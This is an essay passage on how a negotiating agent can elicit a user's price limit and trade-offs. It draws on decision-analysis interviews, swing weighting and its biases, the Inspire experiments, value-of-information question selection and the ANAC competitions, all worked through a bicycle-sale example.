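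Noah Susskind called for "rethinking reservation values" in the subtitle of his 2011 article *Wiggle Room*, and legal practice shows why one might want to. *What's a Bottom Line?*, a post on the dispute resolution blog Indisputably, describes how lawyers begin a case with a vague, tentative limit and make it more precise as they learn more. They estimate what a court would award, then adjust for future legal costs and for things with no market price, such as stress, reputation or the wish for a day in court.

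Suppose a plaintiff has an 80% chance of winning $100,000, expects to spend another $20,000 on the case and would pay $10,000 to avoid the strain of a trial. Their lowest acceptable settlement is $50,000 ($80,000 − $20,000 − $10,000). If a witness then withdraws and the chance of winning falls to 50%, that limit drops to $20,000. It would be a mistake for the plaintiff to keep holding out for $50,000 because they had written it down.

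But according to the blog post, people also often settle in mediation for much less than the limit they came in with, and they may lower that limit repeatedly because the other side refuses to be "reasonable". Some of them have learned that their case was weak, while others have learned only that their opponent is stubborn.

Both sides of this dispute can be right, because fixing the limit protects against giving in, while revising it protects against relying on outdated facts. Even WinWinLose allows a negotiator to revise the limit when their circumstances change or new information affects the value of the deal or the alternative. It rules out revising the limit on the grounds that the talks have taken a long time, the other side seems disappointed, or a new limit would be closer to the latest offer.

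Rowe notes in *More Terms in Negotiation* that when limits do not overlap, no deal is possible unless one of them changes. This can also tempt a negotiator to revise a limit just to reach a deal. Lowering the user's $165 minimum to suit a student who can pay at most $155 would help the user only if $165 was a poor estimate.

### Telling new information from pressure

The agent can separate the two by checking whether the reasons behind the limit have changed. In the bicycle example, these were the shop's $150 offer, the $10 trip, the $120 value of keeping the bicycle and the $25 bother of dealing with a stranger. If the shop cuts its offer to $130, selling there is worth $120 after the trip, the same as keeping the bicycle, so the limit falls from $165 to $145. The agent should then accept the student's $155. If the student only says that $155 is final and sounds annoyed, none of the four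 numbers has changed, so the limit should stay at $165.

A run of low offers can also be evidence of what the next buyer will pay. In the earlier search example, with offers of up to $300 and a cost of $25 to find each buyer, the limit was $200. If the agent learns that offers go no higher than $250, the same calculation gives a limit of about $163. Good information justifies a revision that large, but one buyer's refusal to pay more than $130 would justify a much smaller one.

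The Program on Negotiation warns that people who expect a competitive counterpart may lower their limit unnecessarily before talks start, and that this expectation is often wrong. Even when it is right, it mainly concerns what the buyer will agree to. It might be a reason to expect a lower price or look for another buyer, but it does not reduce what the shop would pay.

Time already spent is another poor reason to revise a limit, and the Kellogg notes advise treating it as a sunk cost. A user who has exchanged 40 messages with a buyer cannot get that effort back by selling for $150, but may reasonably take less to avoid exchanging 40 more with the next buyer. An agent that handles the messages removes most of this effort, so weariness should lower the user's limit less than it would if the user were bargaining alone. The agent can also spare the user some of the pressure by passing on a buyer's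 price and terms without the sighs and complaints.

When the user first gives a limit, the agent can therefore record the reasons along with the number. If the user later writes, "Fine, take $150, I just want it gone," the agent can point out that the shop would also take the bicycle today. By the user's own figures, the stranger's $150 is worth $125 after the bother of dealing with a stranger, and the shop's $150 is worth $140 after the trip. A user who still prefers the stranger has probably changed their mind about the trip or about strangers, and the agent can ask which.

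## Decision-analysis interviews: how trained analysts ask, and how well it works

To learn the reasons behind a limit as well as the number, an agent can use the methods of decision analysts, who have interviewed managers, engineers and officials about hard choices since the 1960s. They break a choice into parts, ask for a judgment about each, and combine the answers with arithmetic. The calculation of the bicycle's $165 limit was a small example of this.

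Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) point out in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* that decision analysis set out to help people overcome biased judgment, yet analysts often face the same biases when they collect the numbers their models need. Some of these biases come from faulty thinking and others from wanting a particular result. Much of an analyst's interview therefore consists of precautions against both kinds.

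### An interview in five stages

The best-known routine comes from the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) describes how the group helped people express what they knew about an uncertain quantity as probabilities. The group's practice also became a handbook, the *Probability Encoding Manual* (Matheson and Stael von Holstein, 1978). The interview has five stages, most of which would work for a question about price.

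The first stage is *motivating*. The analyst explains what the answer is for and looks for reasons the person might skew it. A sales manager who expects a forecast to become next year's quota has a reason to forecast low. The bicycle's owner has a reason to say $200 instead of $150 if they think the agent will bargain from whatever figure they give.

*Structuring* means defining the quantity so precisely that a clairvoyant could give its value without asking for clarification. "What will the bicycle sell for?" fails this test because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether the child seat is included and how long the owner will wait. Without this stage, the analyst and the person could use the same words for different quantities.

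In the *conditioning* stage, the analyst has the person state what they know and any figures they already have in mind, such as the $600 the bicycle cost new. The analyst also asks about extremes: "Suppose it sold for $300. How could that have happened?" People who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it, and explaining an extreme result makes them take it more seriously.

The analyst asks for numbers only after that, in the *encoding* stage. The Stanford group often used a wheel with two coloured sectors of adjustable size. The person chose between two bets with the same prize. One paid if, say, an offer above $200 arrived within a week, and the other paid if the wheel stopped on orange. The analyst adjusted the orange sector until the person found the bets equally good. The sector's share of the wheel then gave the probability of such an offer, so the person never had to name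 a percentage. Analysts avoided starting with a central value because it could anchor later answers.

The last stage is *verifying*. The analyst turns the finished answers into new bets and asks whether the person would act on them. If not, the two go back to an earlier stage.

An agent could use the wheel to ask the owner how likely a better buyer is, since that chance determines the owner's limit when they can keep searching. But past sales would usually give a better estimate than the owner could. The other stages are more useful to the agent, because only the owner can explain what they mean by a price, which figures they have in mind and whether they would act on their answer.

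### Trading one term for another

For choices with several terms, analysts draw on *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. In its basic question, the analyst describes two packages that differ in two terms, then changes one term until the person finds the packages equally good.

Suppose the owner would keep the child seat in either case. They choose $150 with pickup today over $180 with pickup in two weeks, but they would wait for $230. At $204 they can't decide, so avoiding the two-week wait is worth $54 to them. Asking the owner to choose between specific offers puts a dollar amount on a specific delay, which asking "How important is a quick sale?" does not.

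The analyst then checks how the $54 cost of waiting two weeks builds up over that time. If every day of waiting is equally unwelcome, each costs the owner about $3.86, and the student's offer of $205 in four days is worth $189.57 today. That is 43 cents less than the student's other offer of $190 tonight, so the choice hardly matters. But the owner may barely mind the first week and badly need the space in the second. If the first week accounts for only a quarter of the $54, waiting four days costs about $7.71 and the later offer is worth $197.29, so the agent should wait. To find out, the analyst can ask how long a delay would do half the harm of waiting two weeks.

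Analysts also check whether the terms can be valued separately. Keeping the seat might be worth $36 to an owner who has two weeks to unscrew it, but only $10 if the buyer is coming in an hour. Adding a value for the seat to a value for the date would then give the wrong total. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, advise analysts to probe for such dependence often, because it may reveal something nobody has listed, in this case the work of removing the seat.

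John Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa later described a method that needs no scores, which they called *even swaps*. It works on a table of the actual offers. Suppose the owner has three:

| Offer | Price | Pickup | Child seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | $150 | Today | Kept |
| Colleague | $175 | Today | Kept |
| Stranger | $230 | In two weeks | Included |

The colleague pays more than the shop on otherwise identical terms, so the owner can rule out the shop if the trip there is no easier than dealing with the colleague. The stranger's offer is harder to compare, so the agent asks how much less the stranger could pay if they collected the bicycle today and still leave the owner just as satisfied. The owner says $50 less, which makes the offer equivalent to $180 today with the seat included. The agent then asks how much less the owner would accept in order to keep the seat. The owner says $35,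 which makes the offer equivalent to $145 today with the seat kept. Now the two offers differ only in price, and the colleague's is $30 higher.

Each swap involves only two terms, so the owner never has to weigh price, date and seat all at once. The owner can also see why the colleague's offer won and reject any step that seems wrong. But in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, Tuomas Lahtinen and Raimo Hämäläinen found that different sequences of swaps systematically led people to different choices. They traced this to small biases in the individual swaps, including scale compatibility, the tendency to give more weight to a term measured in the same units as the answer. These biases can accumulate when every swap uses dollars. An agent could check the result by repeating the swaps in another order, or by showing the owner the two original offers and asking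 which they prefer.

### Swing weights, and a limit for every package

Even swaps compare offers that have already arrived. An agent that must answer new offers overnight needs a rule it can apply without asking the user again, and *swing weighting* can supply one. A *swing weight* measures a term's importance by the value of moving it from its worst to its best level in the current negotiation.

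For the bicycle, suppose the price could be anywhere from $120 to $300, pickup could be any time from today to two weeks from now, and the owner either includes the child seat or keeps it. The agent asks the owner to imagine the worst package, $120 in two weeks with the seat included, and to choose one term to change to its best value. The owner picks the price, so the rise from $120 to $300 gets 100 points. On that scale, moving pickup from two weeks out to today is worth 30 points to the owner, and keeping the seat is worth 20.

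The price swing is $180, so if each dollar counts equally, a point is worth $1.80. That makes pickup today worth $54 and keeping the seat $36.

For simplicity, suppose again that the owner wouldn't keep the bicycle and that the trip to the shop is as much bother as a stranger. The shop's $150 today, with the seat kept, is then the no-deal alternative. It scores 16.7 points for price, 30 for pickup and 20 for the seat, or 66.7 in all. The limit for any other package is the price at which that package also scores 66.7:

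limit = $150 + $54 if pickup is in two weeks + $36 if the seat is included

| Pickup | Child seat | Lowest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Kept | $150 |
| Today | Included | $186 |
| In two weeks | Kept | $204 |
| In two weeks | Included | $240 |

The owner has one set of preferences but a different price limit for each package. An agent that asked only "What is the least you would take?" and heard "$200" would wrongly refuse $170 today without the seat, which is $20 better than the shop, and wrongly accept $210 in two weeks with the seat, which is $30 worse.

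Missing terms can cost more than a modest error in the price. Suppose a buyer wants the bicycle in two weeks with the seat, and makes one final offer that is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $300. With the correct limit of $240, the owner gains $9.00 on average. If the agent uses the $150 limit, it accepts many offers worse than the shop's, and the owner loses $11.25 on average. The mistake costs $20.25, nine times as much as the $30 error in the earlier example of a buyer's final offer.

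### When the range changes and the points do not

The 30 points for pickup have meaning only relative to the price range that was given 100 points. Suppose the agent learns that serious buyers offer between $150 and $210, so it describes the price swing as $60 instead of $180. The owner's circumstances haven't changed, so if pickup today was worth $54 before, it still is. But $54 is 90% of the new price swing, so the owner should now give price 100 points, pickup 90 and the seat 60.

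Many people would barely change the points. If the owner repeats 100, 30 and 20, each point is worth only 60 cents. That makes pickup today worth $18 and the seat $12, and lowers the limit for a sale in two weeks with the seat from $240 to $180. If $240 was right, an agent using $180 would on average cost the owner the whole $9 they could have gained from the buyer's final offer.

Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjusted their weights too little when the range of a term changed, which researchers call *range insensitivity*. Gregory Fischer reported in 1995 that weights followed the range best when people traded specific amounts against each other, and worst when they rated how important each term was. Swing weighting should do better than plain importance ratings because the analyst states both ends of every range, but a person can hear "from $150 to $210" and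 still answer based on how much money matters to them in general.

Gregory and colleagues would have analysts choose a range that covers every reasonably possible outcome and keep it fixed, so that the same points don't change meaning during the interview. But a fixed range does not show that the owner used the first range properly. The $54 and the $18 come from identical points, and neither figure is right merely because it came first. To help decide between them, the agent could ask, "Would you take $30 less to have it collected today instead of in two weeks?" The owner should say yes if early pickup is worth $54 to them and no if it is worth $18.

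The number of items on the list can also distort weights. Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt showed in 1988 that splitting a term into parts tends to raise its total weight, an effect called *splitting bias*. The owner might want an early pickup because it clears the hallway and ends messages from buyers. They might give early pickup 30 points when asked about it as a whole, but give the hallway and the messages 20 points each when asked about them separately. This would raise the value of early pickup from $54 to $72, though the buyer would be doing nothing extra for the owner.

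In this example, the splitting error costs much less than the range error. It raises the limit from $240 to $258 for a sale in two weeks with the seat. If $240 was right, that costs the owner 81 cents on average. But a thorough agent could list eight kinds of inconvenience beside a single line for price, and the errors would add up. To catch this, the agent can ask the owner to compare the whole group with the price swing, then check that total against the sum of the separate points.

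### Building a value instead of uncovering one

Splitting bias is awkward for decision analysis because the method depends on breaking values into parts. Gregory and colleagues defended this practice in a dispute about environmental surveys, which usually asked people for a single figure, the most they would pay. They said that many economists trusted these overall figures but not separate values for the components. Gregory and colleagues held the opposite view, citing evidence that people simplify complicated objects, often without noticing, and rely on fewer features than they say they do. They also cited a 1977 review by Robyn Dawes, which found that simple combinations of people's judgments about the parts accurately predicted the value of the whole when that value was known.

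A person who gives one overall figure may forget the child seat, while a person given a long list may put too much weight on whichever part the list splits into the most items. For the bicycle, forgetting a term looks like the worse mistake, so a short list of terms should do better than a single question, though the argument for a long list is weaker.

Gregory and colleagues ordered goods by how much market experience people have with them. Groceries are at one end, because people buy them constantly and can easily put a price on them. Appliances, cars and homes come next. Clean air and endangered species are at the far end, where there may be no link between values and money. A used bicycle belongs with the appliances and cars. Its price is fairly easy to judge, but its owner has probably never had to put a price on living with a crowded hallway for two weeks.

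Gregory and colleagues argue that people can hold strong values without having them in dollars, and cite an experiment that Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff published in 1979. People judged how serious a death from various causes was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was a loss of $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another, yet the two groups gave almost the same multiples. On average, a death caused by alcohol was rated at 0.91 times the larger loss and 0.89 times the smaller one, which implies social costs of $910,000 and $8,900. Across 34 causes of death, the two groups' averages correlated at 0.94. Gregory and colleagues allow for other explanations, but think that people knew which deaths they considered worse and had no dollar figure in mind for any of them.

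Like the anchored prices for noise, the owner's points may be a reliable guide to how much pickup matters relative to the seat, but not to what either is worth in dollars. An agent should therefore spend more of its questions on converting the points into money.

Gregory and colleagues proposed a four-step procedure for groups of citizens with a stake in the outcome. The analyst first finds out which features matter to the people affected, instead of letting experts write the list. People then judge each feature on its own scale and say how much each scale should count relative to the others. The analyst adds up the results and converts them into dollars, preferably checking the conversion at several points where both a score and a price are available. Finally, the analyst varies the answers to see which ones change the total.

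The last step, *sensitivity analysis*, can save an agent from asking needless questions. Suppose a buyer offers $260 in two weeks with the seat included. Even if the owner's 20 points for the seat became 30, the limit would be only $258, so the agent can accept without asking about the seat again. If the offer were $245, the same change would turn a good deal into a bad one, so the question would be worth asking.

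The procedure also separates facts from values. Citizens judging a polluted lake don't need to understand its chemistry, because experts can estimate how many fish will die and the citizens can judge how much that matters. An agent and its user can divide the work the same way. Separate judgments also let the analyst leave out considerations that shouldn't count. In a pollution case, people may demand more money because they detest the company responsible, even where the law makes that irrelevant. An owner might add $40 to the price because a buyer was rude. If the $40 is listed separately, the agent can ask whether the owner wants to include it.

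Analysts check answers for consistency throughout the interview. In an example from Gregory and colleagues, someone says that the swing on one scale is worth twice the swing on a second, and that the second is worth four times the swing on a third. The first should then be worth eight times the third, and the analyst asks whether the person agrees. The bicycle owner's 30 and 20 points imply that they would rather have the bicycle collected today than keep the seat. If they say they would keep the seat and wait, the agent can show them the conflict and let them choose which answer to change. These checks catch slips and poorly understood questions, but not an error that affects all the answers, such as one caused by a misleading price range.

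Some people refuse to put a price on what they value. Gregory and colleagues cite a survey on air quality in which 35% of respondents would not name a payment, or named zero, but rated the improvement as valuable on other scales. They expected fewer refusals if analysts asked how valuable something was without asking people to pay for it, but accepted that some people would find any number repugnant. An owner attached to a late parent's bicycle might feel the same, and the agent could leave the price to them.

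Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, developed the comparison with architecture further. If people build their preferences while answering, they argued, then researchers need a "building code" that identifies faults in the construction and gives guidelines for reducing them. Applied to the bicycle, the faults that researchers have documented would give a code something like this:

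| Fault | How it could affect the sale | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten terms | The owner thinks of the child seat only when a buyer asks for it | Go through the terms of similar sales before asking for any weights |
| Range insensitivity | Early pickup gets 30 points whether the price swing is $180 or $60 | Ask about a specific sum for a specific change of date |
| Splitting bias | Early pickup gains weight when the agent lists two benefits of it | Have the owner weigh the group as well as its parts |
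| Scale compatibility | Price gets too much weight because every answer is in dollars | Also offer a choice between two complete packages |
| Unnoticed conflict | The points favour early pickup over the seat, but a choice favours the seat | Show the owner both answers and ask which one to keep |

Payne and colleagues added that the code has to depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. An agent helping the owner form a limit they can defend should remind them of the seat. If the agent is only predicting whether the owner will approve an offer at 11 at night, a reminder might make the prediction worse, because the owner may well forget the seat when the offer comes. Gregory and colleagues similarly argued that a survey meant to predict a public vote should include everything that will sway voters, while one meant to set damages should leave out whatever the law excludes. Before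 a sale, an agent mainly needs a design interview, and it should not treat the result as a forecast of how the owner will react.

### What happens when people score a deal

Researchers can rarely check whether an interview has captured someone's preferences, because they have nothing to compare the answers with. A series of experiments with Inspire, an online negotiation system, avoided this problem by assigning participants someone else's preferences. *The Accuracy of Symmetric Negotiation Support Based on Scoring Systems* (Wachowicz and Roszkowska, 2018) describes the usual case, in which one participant represents a musician and another an entertainment company. The two negotiate the number of songs and promotional concerts, the royalties and a signing bonus, with 240 possible contracts.

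Each participant read a description of their principal's priorities, with drawings in which larger circles or longer bars meant greater importance. They then divided 100 points among the four terms. The best option for each term received all of that term's points and the worst received none, so the points worked as swing weights. Inspire used them to score every offer during the talks. The researchers could measure the circles and bars, so they knew roughly what the scores should have been.

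Most participants made mistakes. In a round with circles, 39% of those acting for the company and 22% of those acting for the musician put everything in the right order. In a later round with bars, the figure for the musician's side was again 22%. The test measured only whether participants gave larger numbers to larger shapes, but a single misplaced option in any of the five rankings counted as a failure.

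Between 70% and 80% of those acting for the musician correctly ranked the options for concerts, royalties and the bonus, where the musician always preferred either more or less. Fewer ranked the options for songs correctly, because the musician preferred more songs up to 14 but liked 15 less. Fewest of all correctly ranked the four terms by importance, with 34.5% right for circles and 28% for bars. Two of the terms were equally important, so anyone who gave them slightly different points was marked wrong. But even when the researchers allowed a difference of up to five points between those two in the round with circles, 46% still got the order wrong.

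The layout may have contributed, because the scoring screen listed the last two terms in a different order from the description, and the researchers suspect that many participants did not notice. An agent's interview could easily cause the same confusion if it discussed price, pickup and seat in one order and then asked for points in another.

Kersten, Roszkowska and Wachowicz also found, in *Representative Decision-Making and the Propensity to Use Round and Sharp Numbers*, that participants used round numbers more often than "sharp" ones such as 32. Participants who relied more on round numbers were less accurate, and the most accurate used a mixture. Rounding may explain only part of this, since someone in a hurry is likely both to round and to misread the drawings. For the bicycle owner, rounding a weight to the nearest ten changes it by at most five points, or $9 with the wide price range.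 A $9 error in the limit costs about 20 cents on average when the buyer makes one final offer. Getting the order of the terms wrong is more serious. Kersten, Roszkowska and Wachowicz (2018) found more generally that negotiators used mental shortcuts while preparing their scores, and took the errors as a sign that negotiators need better tools at that stage.

Inaccurate scores misled participants about how the talks were going. A participant with the wrong weights could mistake the other side's concession for a step backwards. In the round with circles, by one measure, the most accurate group on the musician's side read 93% of moves as their principal would have, compared with 83% for the middle group. With bars, the figures were 86% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance.

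The effect on the contracts was less clear. In the round with circles, participants who had ranked everything correctly for the musician reached contracts worth 81.3 points to the principal on average. The others averaged 76.5 but overrated their contracts, scoring them at 80.8. On the company's side, accurate and inaccurate participants reached contracts of similar value, but the inaccurate ones again overrated theirs, scoring them at 77.7 points when they were worth 72.9 to the principal. With bars, participants did not significantly overrate their contracts. When the researchers divided the musician's side into three groups by accuracy, neighbouring groups mostly did not differ significantly in the points they won for the principal.

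One reason may be that the talks often ended in the same few contracts. Of 240 possible contracts, five accounted for half of all agreements in the round with circles and almost 60% in the round with bars. Someone with inaccurate scores could still end up at one of these popular contracts. A bicycle sale would probably produce different numbers, because the students negotiated more terms and had a course grade at stake. The false confidence is a more general concern, since an agent that reports "this deal scores 81 out of 100" may only be repeating the owner's mistaken points.

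These experiments leave out the hardest part of the agent's task, because the participants' principals had fixed priorities and the drawings showed them plainly. The bicycle's owner has to work out what they want and then put it into points, which leaves more room for error. Software, however, copies numbers reliably and would not overlook a reordered list. The most useful lesson for an agent is that participants in the Inspire data who got the rankings right also assigned more accurate points. An agent could therefore ask the owner to rank the swings first, read the ranking back ("So you'd rather have it collected today than keep the seat?") and ask for points only once the owner agrees.

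### Does a longer interview lead to a better deal?

Instead of assigning points, people can rank a few complete packages, and software can infer the weights from the ranking. This seems easier, because the owner would only have to say, for example, that selling the bicycle and seat for $200 today is better than selling the bicycle alone for $210 in two weeks. Wachowicz and Roszkowska compared the two approaches by the contract that each would lead a neutral adviser to recommend as fair. They chose that contract using the *Nash bargaining solution*, which picks the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal.

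Errors in the scores could change that recommendation a good deal. With the principals' true scores, the fair contract had seven concerts, 14 songs, royalties of 2.5% and a $200,000 payment. With one pair of participants' scores, the method recommended the same 14 songs but only five concerts, royalties of 2% and $150,000. Recommendations based on points and on ranked packages did not differ significantly in average quality, but points led to the true fair contract more often. This only modestly supports points, because the researchers simulated the rankings from what participants had already declared, and people ranking the packages themselves might have made fewer or different mistakes.

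An earlier Inspire experiment came closer to testing how better information about preferences affects the final deal. Participants who received their principal's priorities as numbers and used the system's analytical tools reached significantly better contracts than participants without the tools. When the priorities came only in words and pictures, the tools made no difference. The tools seem to have helped only when the numbers entered into them were accurate. But the researchers supplied those numbers, so the result does not show that an interview could have produced them.

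Very little research compares the deals people get after full interviews with the deals they get after simple questions. Gregory and colleagues proposed their procedure without testing it against asking a single question. The Inspire experiments mostly compare careful scorers with careless ones, and careful people may bargain better for other reasons. A direct test would assign sellers at random to a one-line question, a short list of trade-offs or a full interview, let the same agent negotiate for all of them, and ask some weeks later whether they would make the same sale again. Until someone runs that test, the case for asking about pickup and the child seat rests mainly on estimates of what those terms are worth. For a $150 bicycle, those estimates justify two or three questions about terms rather than an hour with an analyst.

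## Computational models: choosing which question to ask, and when to stop

Whether an agent should ask the bicycle's owner a third question depends on how much the answer could improve the deal and how much the question would bother the owner. Researchers have built negotiation programs that keep track of what the user might want, estimate the value of each possible question, and stop asking when no remaining question is worth the bother.

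### Representing a user the agent does not know

Many of these programs hold a probability distribution over the user's possible limits. Before asking anything, an agent might treat every limit from $120 to $180 as equally likely. If the user says they would take $155 and never makes mistakes, the agent drops all the limits above $155. If one answer in five is wrong, the agent keeps the higher limits but makes them less likely. The chance that the limit is below $155 was 58% before the question, and a "yes" raises it to 85%. A second "yes" raises it to 96% if the errors are independent.

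Other programs keep only a set of possible limits, without probabilities, and remove those that conflict with an answer.

When a deal has several terms, the agent is uncertain about a whole *utility function*, a formula that scores every package, usually from 0 to 1. The swing weights for price, pickup and the child seat defined one such function. An agent that doesn't know the weights can assign probabilities to the combinations the user might have.

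### What one question is worth

Suppose a buyer offers $155 and will not go higher, and the user's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $120 to $180. The limit averages $150, so accepting without asking gains the user $5 on average. Refusing gains nothing, so an agent that can't ask should accept.

If the agent asks, "Would you take $155?", a truthful user says yes whenever their limit is below $155, which has a probability of 35/60. In those cases the limit averages $137.50 and the sale gains $17.50. The agent refuses in the other cases, so the expected gain is

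35/60 × $17.50 = $10.21

The question is therefore worth $5.21, and the agent should ask it if the bother costs the user less than that. This is the *value of information*, the expected improvement in a decision from asking a question before making it:

value of a question = expected gain from the best action after each answer − expected gain from the best action now

The $5.21 is also the average loss the question prevents by avoiding bad sales. If one answer in five is wrong, the agent makes only 80% of the good sales and still makes 20% of the bad ones. The expected gain falls to 0.8 × $10.21 − 0.2 × $5.21, or about $7.13, and the question is worth $2.13. Its value falls to zero when slightly more than a third of answers are wrong.

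A question's value also depends on the price it mentions. Asking about $150 would divide the possible limits exactly in half, but it is worth only $5.00, and asking about $165 is worth $4.38. The difference is larger if the buyer has offered $175. Asking about $150 is then worthless, because users who say no have an average limit of $165, so the agent would accept the offer either way. Asking about $175 is worth 21 cents, since the user would almost certainly say yes.

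### Guarding against the worst case

An agent without probabilities can't calculate an average gain, but it can limit the damage from a mistake. *Regret* is how much worse off the user is than they would have been with the best action for their true limit. Under the *minimax regret* rule, the agent picks the action whose maximum regret is smallest.

If the offer is $155, accepting could cost the user up to $25 (if their limit is $180) and refusing could cost up to $35 (if their limit is $120), so the agent should accept. If the agent can first ask about $150, it can accept with no regret after a "yes" and refuse with at most $5 of regret after a "no". Asking about $155 instead removes all regret.

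Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues applied this rule to problems such as configuring a product, where the user's utility function has many unknown parts. Their yes-or-no questions ask whether one part lies above some bound. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, used *standard gambles*, which ask people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The coloured wheel in the Stanford interviews worked similarly. Both groups looked for questions that reduce the maximum regret quickly.

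Minimax regret is useful when an agent has no data on similar users, but one far-fetched possibility can determine the agent's decision. If the agent can't rule out that the bicycle is a keepsake with a limit of $250, accepting $155 could cost the user $95. An agent following the rule would then refuse, however unlikely the $250 limit is.

### Asking for values or for comparisons

A *value query* asks what a package is worth to the user, and a *comparison query* asks which of two packages they prefer. In *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, Robu and Klein (2025) counted how many of each a mediator needed to find deals that could not be improved for one side without hurting the other. In simulated negotiations over 20 to 100 yes-or-no terms, the mediator needed about 4 to 5.5 times as many comparison queries as value queries.

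A number carries more information than a "yes" or "no", but the simulated negotiators could give exact numbers without effort. Robu and Klein's model also assumes procedure invariance, which people often violate. Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag, in *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models*, instead built a model that learns from comparisons, so the user never has to give a number.

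An agent may also need only a small part of the user's preferences. Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, studied auctions in which people can bid on bundles of items. As the number of items grew, bidders had to reveal a smaller share of their valuations, shrinking towards zero. They also let bidders give approximate answers and refine them only when necessary. The owner's earlier range of $150 to $190 would work the same way.

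Magra, Baarslag and Spreij, in *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* (2023), designed comparisons that each eliminate half of the remaining possibilities. In the bicycle example, the agent would first ask whether the user prefers the best price with late pickup and no seat, or early pickup with the worst price and no seat. If the user picks the best price, the agent would add the seat to the early-pickup offer and ask again. With the earlier weights of 100 for price, 30 for pickup and 20 for the seat, the user would pick the best price both times.

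Those two answers eliminate three quarters of the possible weights. Magra and colleagues found that random questions, with redundant ones left out, did better than this guaranteed reduction in only 10% to 26% of cases. But the agent has learned only that the $180 swing in price is worth more than early pickup and the seat together. The limit for a sale in two weeks with the seat could still be anywhere from $150 to $330. The agent would need to ask another question to decide whether to accept $230 for that package.

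### Two stopping rules

Baarslag and Gerding (2015), in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, worked out when an agent should stop asking the user questions. Their agent has a list of possible deals, a probability distribution for the user's utility from each one, and an estimate of how likely the other side is to accept it. Asking about a deal reveals its exact utility but bothers the user. The agent already knows the user's limit. It can propose or accept only deals it has asked about, because any other deal might fall below that limit.

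If the other side accepts a deal with probability *p*, and the agent expects to get *a* by continuing after a refusal, proposing a deal with utility *U* is worth

v = pU + (1 − p)a

The agent then gives each deal it has not asked about an index *z*, the solution to

expected value of max(v − z, 0) = cost of asking

A deal's index, *z*, is the value at which an agent that already had something worth *z* would be indifferent between asking about the deal and stopping. The same condition set the seller's limit when each new buyer cost $25 to find. The agent asks about the deal with the highest remaining index and stops once the best deal it knows is worth more than every remaining index. Baarslag and Gerding proved that this rule is optimal by showing that their problem matches one Martin Weitzman solved in 1979, in which a person pays to open boxes containing unknown prizes.

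In one example, an agent is buying software for Alice shortly before the deadline. She gets a payoff of 0.2 if there is no deal, and each question lowers her payoff by 0.2. The seller has offered two deals, the first worth anywhere from 0 to 1 to her and the second from 0.4 to 0.6. A third deal would be worth 0.8 to 0.9, but the seller has only a 50% chance of accepting it. The indices of the three deals are about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.325, respectively. The agent should therefore start by asking about the first deal and accept it if it is worth more than 0.325. Otherwise, it should ask about the third deal and propose it. This plan gives Alice about 0.353 on average after subtracting 0.2 for each question, compared with 0.325 if the agent asks only about the third deal.

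Baarslag and Gerding tested the rule in 200 simulated scenarios with 10 possible deals each. When a question cost between 0.1 and 0.7, the rule did significantly better than asking at random, asking about everything or asking about whichever deals looked best on average. When questions were free, it did as well as asking about everything. Above a cost of about 0.65, it was best to ask nothing and walk away. This result depends on the ban on accepting an unknown deal. In the bicycle example, an agent that couldn't ask would still gain the user $5.00 on average by accepting the $155.

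*The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) removed this ban. Its agent plans a series of offers using its current beliefs, then calculates how much better the best plan would be after each possible answer to a question. It asks the question with the largest expected improvement after subtracting the cost of asking, updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation. Because it looks only one question ahead, it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together, but considering every possible sequence would take far too much computation.

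In one example of the method, an agent negotiates for a household that trades energy with a neighbour. One deal has a known utility, and the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The agent plans to propose the uncertain deal first because its average utility is 0.75. It could first ask the user whether that deal is worth more than 0.75. A "no" would lower the average to 0.625. If the known deal is worth 0.6, the agent would keep its plan whatever the answer, so the question has no value. If the known deal is worth 0.7, a "no" would lead the agent to propose that deal first, and the question is worth about 0.009 when the neighbour has a 50% chance of accepting each deal.

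Baarslag and Kaisers then ran simulations in three standard scenarios, including the sale of a laptop. At every cost per question, their agent did better than agents whose questions halved the uncertainty. It also did significantly better than an agent that asked nothing, as long as each question cost less than 6% of the best attainable result. Mohammad and Nakadai (2019), in *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation*, extended this work with a method that chooses both which deal and which level of utility to ask about.

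The simulated users in Baarslag and Kaisers's experiments always answered truthfully. In Baarslag and Gerding's experiments, the users gave exact answers, and the agent's probabilities correctly described how the simulation generated the users' preferences. These experiments show that the rules work well with accurate answers, but they do not test whether people can give them.

### Competitions with incomplete preferences

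Researchers also compare such methods in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual tournament that began in 2010. In 2019, each agent received a ranking of some of the possible deals instead of its user's utility function. *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) reports that the winner, AgentGG, reached deals worth 0.76 to its user on average. AgentGG estimated the missing preferences by counting which terms appeared in which deals. The organisers concluded that agents could reconstruct enough of a utility function from a partial ranking to negotiate well. But they had generated the rankings from complete utility functions, so these contained no mistakes.

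*Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis, 2020) describes an agent that finds the utility function that best fits a partial ranking before the talks and asks nothing afterwards. In simulations, it did better than winners of earlier negotiation competitions.

In 2020 the organisers let agents ask how a deal compared with others, for a small penalty per question. Yildirim, Sunman and Aydoğan (2023), in *AhBuNe Agent*, describe the winning design and give the finalists' results:

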